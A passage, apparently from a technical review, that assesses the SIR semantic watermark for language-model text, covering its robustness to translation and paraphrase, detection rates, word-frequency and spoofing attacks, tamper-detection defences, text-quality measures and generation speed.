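| Kirchenbauer, three tokens hashed | 0.999 | 0.199 | 0.027 | 0.019 |

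To find out which part of DEW helps with translation, Schäfer and colleagues shuffled the token vectors so that similar words no longer had similar biases. This version still used the meaning of the context, as SIR does. With λ = 2.0, shuffling reduced DEW's TPR for German from 0.438 to 0.043. Removing the meaning of the context instead reduced it to 0.005, so DEW needs both. For paraphrases, the shuffled version scored higher than full DEW (0.570 against 0.352). Schäfer and colleagues observe that it started with a stronger mark at the same λ, so the advantage may have little to do with the meaning of the tokens.

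The detection rates for translated text rely on thresholds that Schäfer and colleagues set on unmarked English text. They warn that unmarked translations may score differently, so the true false-alarm rates may not be 1% or 5%. This matters for DEW. At the nominal 5% threshold with λ = 2.0, the detector caught 85.7% of the marked German translations, but when they compared marked with unmarked German translations directly, the marked text scored higher in only about 71% of random pairs.

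These two figures are incompatible with a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, the marked text would be above the threshold and the unmarked text below it in 0.857 × 0.95 ≈ 81% of pairs, so the marked text would score higher in at least 81% of pairs. It does so in only 71%, which means the threshold must flag at least 17% of unmarked German translations. Part of DEW's apparent success with translation therefore comes from a higher false-alarm rate. SIR's rates also rely on English thresholds, so 0.211 may overstate or understate how well its detector recognises marked German text.

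### Detection without any edits

In most of these tests, the detector recognised the SIR mark almost every time before any attack. *MarkSec* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found much weaker detection with newer instruction-following models. It used 100 prompts from each of three datasets and aimed for a false-positive rate of 1%. Each range in the table covers several runs on unattacked text with the same model and prompts.

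| Prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 web text | 0.49–0.62 | 0.69–0.77 | 0.91–0.93 |
| Book reports | 0.54–0.68 | 0.59–0.90 | 0.77–0.84 |
| Dolly instructions | 0.00–0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On prompts from Dolly, a dataset of instructions for training chatbots, SIR's detector found the mark in essentially none of the texts. The Kirchenbauer mark remained detectable in 77% to 90% of texts on the same prompts, so responses to them can carry a detectable watermark. Li and colleagues do not explain the failure. On the C4 texts in which the detector found the SIR mark, their removal attacks succeeded 55% to 96% of the time, depending on the attack and the model.

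## Security, text quality and speed

SIR's resistance to editing is useful only while the colouring rule stays private. Liu and colleagues consider an observer who knows how the method works and has collected many marked texts, but has neither the trained network nor the vocabulary mapping. They first estimate how many rules this observer would have to learn.

### Counting the rules

Liu and colleagues state that KGW-k has |V|^k rules for a vocabulary of |V| tokens. This fits the numbering in their experiments if a rule means the colour of one token in one context. With 50,000 tokens, KGW-4 has 50,000³ lists, and each list colours 50,000 tokens, which makes 50,000⁴ or about 6 × 10¹⁸ rules.

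In SIR, every possible preceding text is a context of its own. For texts of up to T tokens, the count is

Σ_{i=1}^{T} |V|^i,

which comes to about 10⁹⁴⁰ for T = 200.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this count is far too high, because texts with similar meanings have nearly the same list. The network also has only 1,000 outputs, nearly all of them close to +1 or −1, so it can produce at most about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10³⁰¹, different colourings. With the 300 outputs in MarkLLM's configuration, the limit is about 10⁹⁰. Far fewer lists may occur in practice, and an attacker needs to know only the colours of common words in the kind of text they want to alter.

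Liu and colleagues consider the overlap between rules too complex to calculate, so they measured how well an attack works instead.

### The word-frequency test

Liu and colleagues used the attack that defeats Unigram's fixed list. They generated 2,000 marked texts of 200 tokens each and counted how often 181 common words appeared. They labelled a word green if it was more frequent than in ordinary text. The share of correct labels measures how much of the rule the attacker has recovered, and guessing would give about 50%. For the Kirchenbauer schemes, they counted each word separately after a fixed set of preceding tokens.

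SIR was about as hard to decode as KGW-4. Liu and colleagues then tested the attack on texts about a single subject, using encyclopedia entries sorted into categories and subcategories. The attack worked slightly better within a broad category such as species, and better still within a subcategory such as animals. Even within subcategories, SIR was much harder to decode than KGW-3.

The subject of the texts matters because texts with similar meanings share a green list. A rough calculation, not from the paper, shows how much this can reveal about a word's colour. Suppose 80% of the tokens in marked text are green, which corresponds to a score of 0.6. Green words then appear about 1.6 times as often as usual, and red words 0.4 times as often. In 400,000 tokens, a word that normally makes up 0.1% of the text should occur 400 times, with a standard deviation of about 20. If the word is green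 in half of the texts, the count stays near 400. If it is green in 60% of them, the expected count is 448, which stands out slightly. If it is green in 98%, the count rises to about 630 and the colour is obvious.

Training pushes each word towards being green in half of all texts, so SIR is best suited to resist attacks that count words across many subjects. The tests within categories are more informative. A bank's customer-service chatbot, for example, produces large amounts of text on a few subjects, which are perhaps more closely related than the entries in an encyclopedia's animal section. Liu and colleagues did not test the dataset's third, finer level of categories because it had too few texts per category.

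The test also treats each word separately. Since groups of tokens share a network output, an observer who worked out the groups could combine the evidence from all the tokens in each. The result therefore shows that SIR resists one simple statistical attack, but not whether it would resist an attack designed for it.

Schäfer and colleagues later tested a newer forgery attack, but only on DEW, their own related watermark. The attacker learns from marked text which words tend to follow which, then tries to write text that the detector will accept. After the attacker had seen 2,000 marked texts, 2.5% of the forgeries passed at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 97% of genuine marked texts.

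*Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (An, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a different watermark based on meaning in a very narrow setting, with 5,000 marked versions of a single text. Of the 50 to 200 most frequent tokens, 53% to 66% were green, compared with 80% to 82% for the Kirchenbauer scheme. The lower share is encouraging, but unlike the test of SIR, this attack did not compare the token counts with those in ordinary text, so it made less use of the data.

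The test of SIR assumes a private network and mapping, so its result does not apply to MarkLLM's public default files. A provider that replaces its network and mapping must keep the old versions to recognise texts already in circulation.

### Forgery by small edits

Someone can also misuse a watermark without learning anything about its rule. If a model writes that a committee approved a plan, an editor can change "approved" to "rejected" and leave the rest alone. The detector will still find the mark, and the provider's model will appear to have made a false statement. Researchers call this piggyback spoofing.

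Any watermark that survives editing is open to forgery through small changes to marked text. In a text of 200 tokens, changing the colour of one token moves SIR's score by only 0.01. SIR bases each word's list only on the preceding text, so an edit leaves the lists for earlier words unchanged. Later words would lose the mark if the embedding changed enough, so a watermark based on meaning could in principle resist such forgery. But *A Reinforcement Learning Framework for Robust and Secure LLM Watermarking* (2025) points out that general-purpose embedding models often miss a large change in meaning when only a few words differ.

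Li, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *DualGuard*, tested whether SIR and eight other existing watermarks could tell paraphrases of marked texts from hostile rewrites of them. A language model produced both kinds of text. They measured this by AUC, the share of random pairs, one text of each kind, in which the hostile rewrite gets the higher score, so 0.5 is chance. SIR's AUC ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 across two language models and two datasets. None of the other eight watermarks exceeded 0.58.

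An AUC below 0.5 means that tampering lowered the score somewhat more than paraphrasing did. For SIR, the tampered text had the lower score in 55% to 66% of pairs, which is too weak a signal to rely on. The tampered texts in this test differed from the originals about as much as the paraphrases did, so an edit to a single word should be even harder to detect.

DualGuard's defence extends SIR's design. Its network has two sets of outputs, trained to agree on harmless text and disagree on malicious text. Strong disagreement in a marked text suggests tampering. The detector then checks which set of outputs matches the hostile passages, to judge whether the model wrote them or someone added them later. The AUC for recognising tampering was 0.92 to 0.96, but at a 5% false-alarm rate the detector caught only 26% to 78% of the tampered texts. The training labels came from a classifier that recognises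 negative sentiment, so the network is not specifically trained to detect a changed date or dose.

An and colleagues address the dependence on preceding text. Their method first produces an unmarked answer, then has the language model paraphrase it using a green list based on the whole answer's meaning. A change anywhere can therefore alter the list for every word. They trained the network that produces the lists on sets of three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a version with reversed sentiment or added hate speech. Training made the lists for the first two more alike and the list for the third less like them.

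They compared their method with ATW, which, like SIR, uses the meaning of the preceding text. When the sentiment of news articles was reversed, ATW's detector still scored the altered text higher than unmarked text in 96.5% of pairs. With the new method, this happened in 34.7% of pairs, so the mark had effectively disappeared. Both methods reached about 72% after an ordinary paraphrase, so the defence lost little robustness compared with ATW. It requires the model to write every answer twice.

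*Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) objects that this is still a single signal, which has to survive some edits and break under others. It instead proposes Cocktail, which combines two signals in every token, following a technique for images that pairs a robust watermark with a fragile one. If only the robust watermark survives, the text probably came from the model but someone has changed it.

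SIR has no such second signal. A positive result is evidence that the model produced much of the wording, but it does not show that the model generated any particular claim in the text.

### Text quality

A watermark sometimes makes a model choose a word it would otherwise have avoided. The most common measure of the damage is perplexity, which a reference language model calculates from the probability p_j it gives to each of the N tokens:

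perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ_j log p_j).

A perplexity of 8 means that the reference model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Liu and colleagues found that SIR raised perplexity slightly, but a little less than the Kirchenbauer schemes. They suggest that a watermark based on meaning may lead to more consistent wording. Pan and colleagues measured a much larger increase with MarkLLM, from 8.2 for unmarked text to 13.9 for SIR and 13.6 for the Kirchenbauer scheme. In the test by Schäfer and colleagues, SIR again had lower perplexity than the Kirchenbauer scheme, with a median of 9.8 against 10.5. The absolute values are not comparable across studies because the language models and settings differed. Overall, the results show no clear advantage in perplexity for either scheme.

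Task-specific tests check whether the output works or compare it with a reference. Higher scores in the table are better. BLEU measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human translation.

| Task | Unmarked | SIR | Kirchenbauer |
|---|---|---|---|
| French to English, WMT14 (BLEU) | 37.9 | 36.8 | 36.5 |
| German to English, WMT14 (BLEU) | 38.5 | 37.9 | 37.7 |
| German to English, WMT16 (BLEU) | 31.8 | 28.8 | 28.2 |
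| Programming problems solved (%) | 43 | 37 | 34 |
| Code completion (similarity to original) | 51.2 | 47.1 | 48.8 |
| Long answers (overlap with reference) | 23.9 | 22.3 | 23.9 |
| Summaries (overlap with reference) | 22.0 | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| Short factual answers (F1 × 100) | 33.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |

Liu and colleagues ran the WMT14 translations, using KGW-1 as the Kirchenbauer scheme. Pan and colleagues ran the WMT16 translations and the programming problems. Li, Ren and colleagues ran the other four tasks. SIR did slightly better than the Kirchenbauer scheme in its own group's tests and mostly worse in the others. In code completion and long answers, it lowered scores more than any other watermark that Li, Ren and colleagues tested.

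Many of these differences are small. Pan and colleagues used 100 programming problems, so SIR's lead over the Kirchenbauer scheme is three problems. Both watermarks also appear to improve scores on short factual answers by two points. A watermark adds no knowledge, so this gain is probably chance, and it roughly indicates how uncertain the other scores are.

Schäfer and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare marked and unmarked continuations of the same prompt. It compared each pair twice, with the order reversed, and a text won only if it was preferred both times. The preference score is the share of pairs won by the marked text minus the share won by the unmarked text. SIR scored −0.261, the worst of all the schemes tested, compared with −0.113 for the Kirchenbauer scheme and −0.002 for SynthID-Text. SIR's score varied by about 0.03 in either direction across three runs, so its gap to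 the Kirchenbauer scheme is unlikely to be due to chance.

SIR had better perplexity than the Kirchenbauer scheme in the same test, but perplexity and the preference score measure different things. Perplexity is low when each word is easy to predict. Repetition makes words easier to predict, so a repetitive text can have excellent perplexity and still be bad. A judge who reads the whole text can notice that it is repetitive or has drifted from the prompt. The measures can also disagree in the other direction, as with ATW, which had the highest perplexity of all the schemes (11.1) but a preference score of only −0.048.

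Repetition may explain part of SIR's result. Its list changes slowly within a text, so it keeps favouring the same words. Liu and colleagues found a repetition rate of 0.11 for pairs of words in SIR's output, compared with 0.07 for KGW-4 and 0.14 for KGW-1, whose list never changes. Schäfer and colleagues prevented the model from repeating any sequence of four tokens, but shorter repetitions could still occur. They did not investigate why SIR's texts did poorly with the judge.

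A watermark's strength also affects text quality. When Schäfer and colleagues raised DEW's strength from 2.0 to 2.5, its preference score fell from −0.046 to −0.108, so a scheme's rank depends partly on the strength chosen for the test. They used δ = 1 for SIR and δ = 2 for the Kirchenbauer scheme, which gives both the same gap between green and red logits, but some other schemes, such as SynthID-Text, have no equivalent setting.

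Quality comparisons are fairer between schemes that are about equally easy to detect. SIR had a lower preference score than the Kirchenbauer scheme but much better detection after paraphrase. ATW matched SIR's detection after paraphrase with a far better preference score, which suggests that a watermark can survive paraphrase with less damage to the text than SIR causes.

Dang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Watermarking with Minimal Semantic Distortion for IP Protection*, raise a different concern, that watermarks change facts. In their example, a model continues a news report on the stock market. The Nasdaq falls 0.7% in the unmarked version and 0.6% in the SIR version. The prompt contains neither figure, so the model made up both, and two unmarked continuations could differ in the same way. The example shows that a watermark can change which details a model invents, but not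 that it makes them less accurate.

### Speed

SIR slows generation because it has to run an embedding model alongside the language model. Liu and colleagues timed the generation of 200 tokens on a V100, an older Nvidia graphics processor. LLaMA-7B took 5.76 seconds without the watermark and 7.23 seconds with it, an increase of 26%. The smaller OPT-1.3B went from 3.14 to 4.98 seconds, an increase of 59%, because the embedding model takes up a larger share of the total time when the language model is fast.

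The two models do not need each other's output, so they can run at the same time. Running them in parallel reduced the time for LLaMA-7B to 5.81 seconds, almost the same as without a watermark. With a larger version of the embedding model, the times were 7.83 seconds in sequence and 5.94 in parallel.

Schäfer and colleagues measured a greater slowdown with MarkLLM and Llama-3.2-3B, where SIR increased the time per text from 3.79 to 7.15 seconds. The Kirchenbauer scheme took 3.80 seconds and ATW took 10.16. Their tests paired the larger embedding model with a small language model, the combination for which SIR causes the largest relative slowdown.

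Detection took 0.28 seconds per text with SIR, about seven times as long as the 0.04 seconds with the Kirchenbauer scheme. SIR's detector has to recompute the text's embeddings, while the Kirchenbauer detector only needs hashes. The difference is negligible for a single essay, but at these speeds a million texts would take about 78 hours instead of 11.

The detector reconstructs the lists for a whole text in 0.28 seconds, yet SIR added 3.36 seconds to generation. This suggests that much of the delay comes from how the toolkit runs the embedding model during generation, and that better code could avoid it. Results from Dang and colleagues also suggest that speed depends heavily on the code. In their test with LLaMA-2, SIR added 3.9 seconds to an average generation time of 4.7 seconds, while the Kirchenbauer scheme, which added almost no time in the test by Schäfer and colleagues, added 13.7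 seconds.
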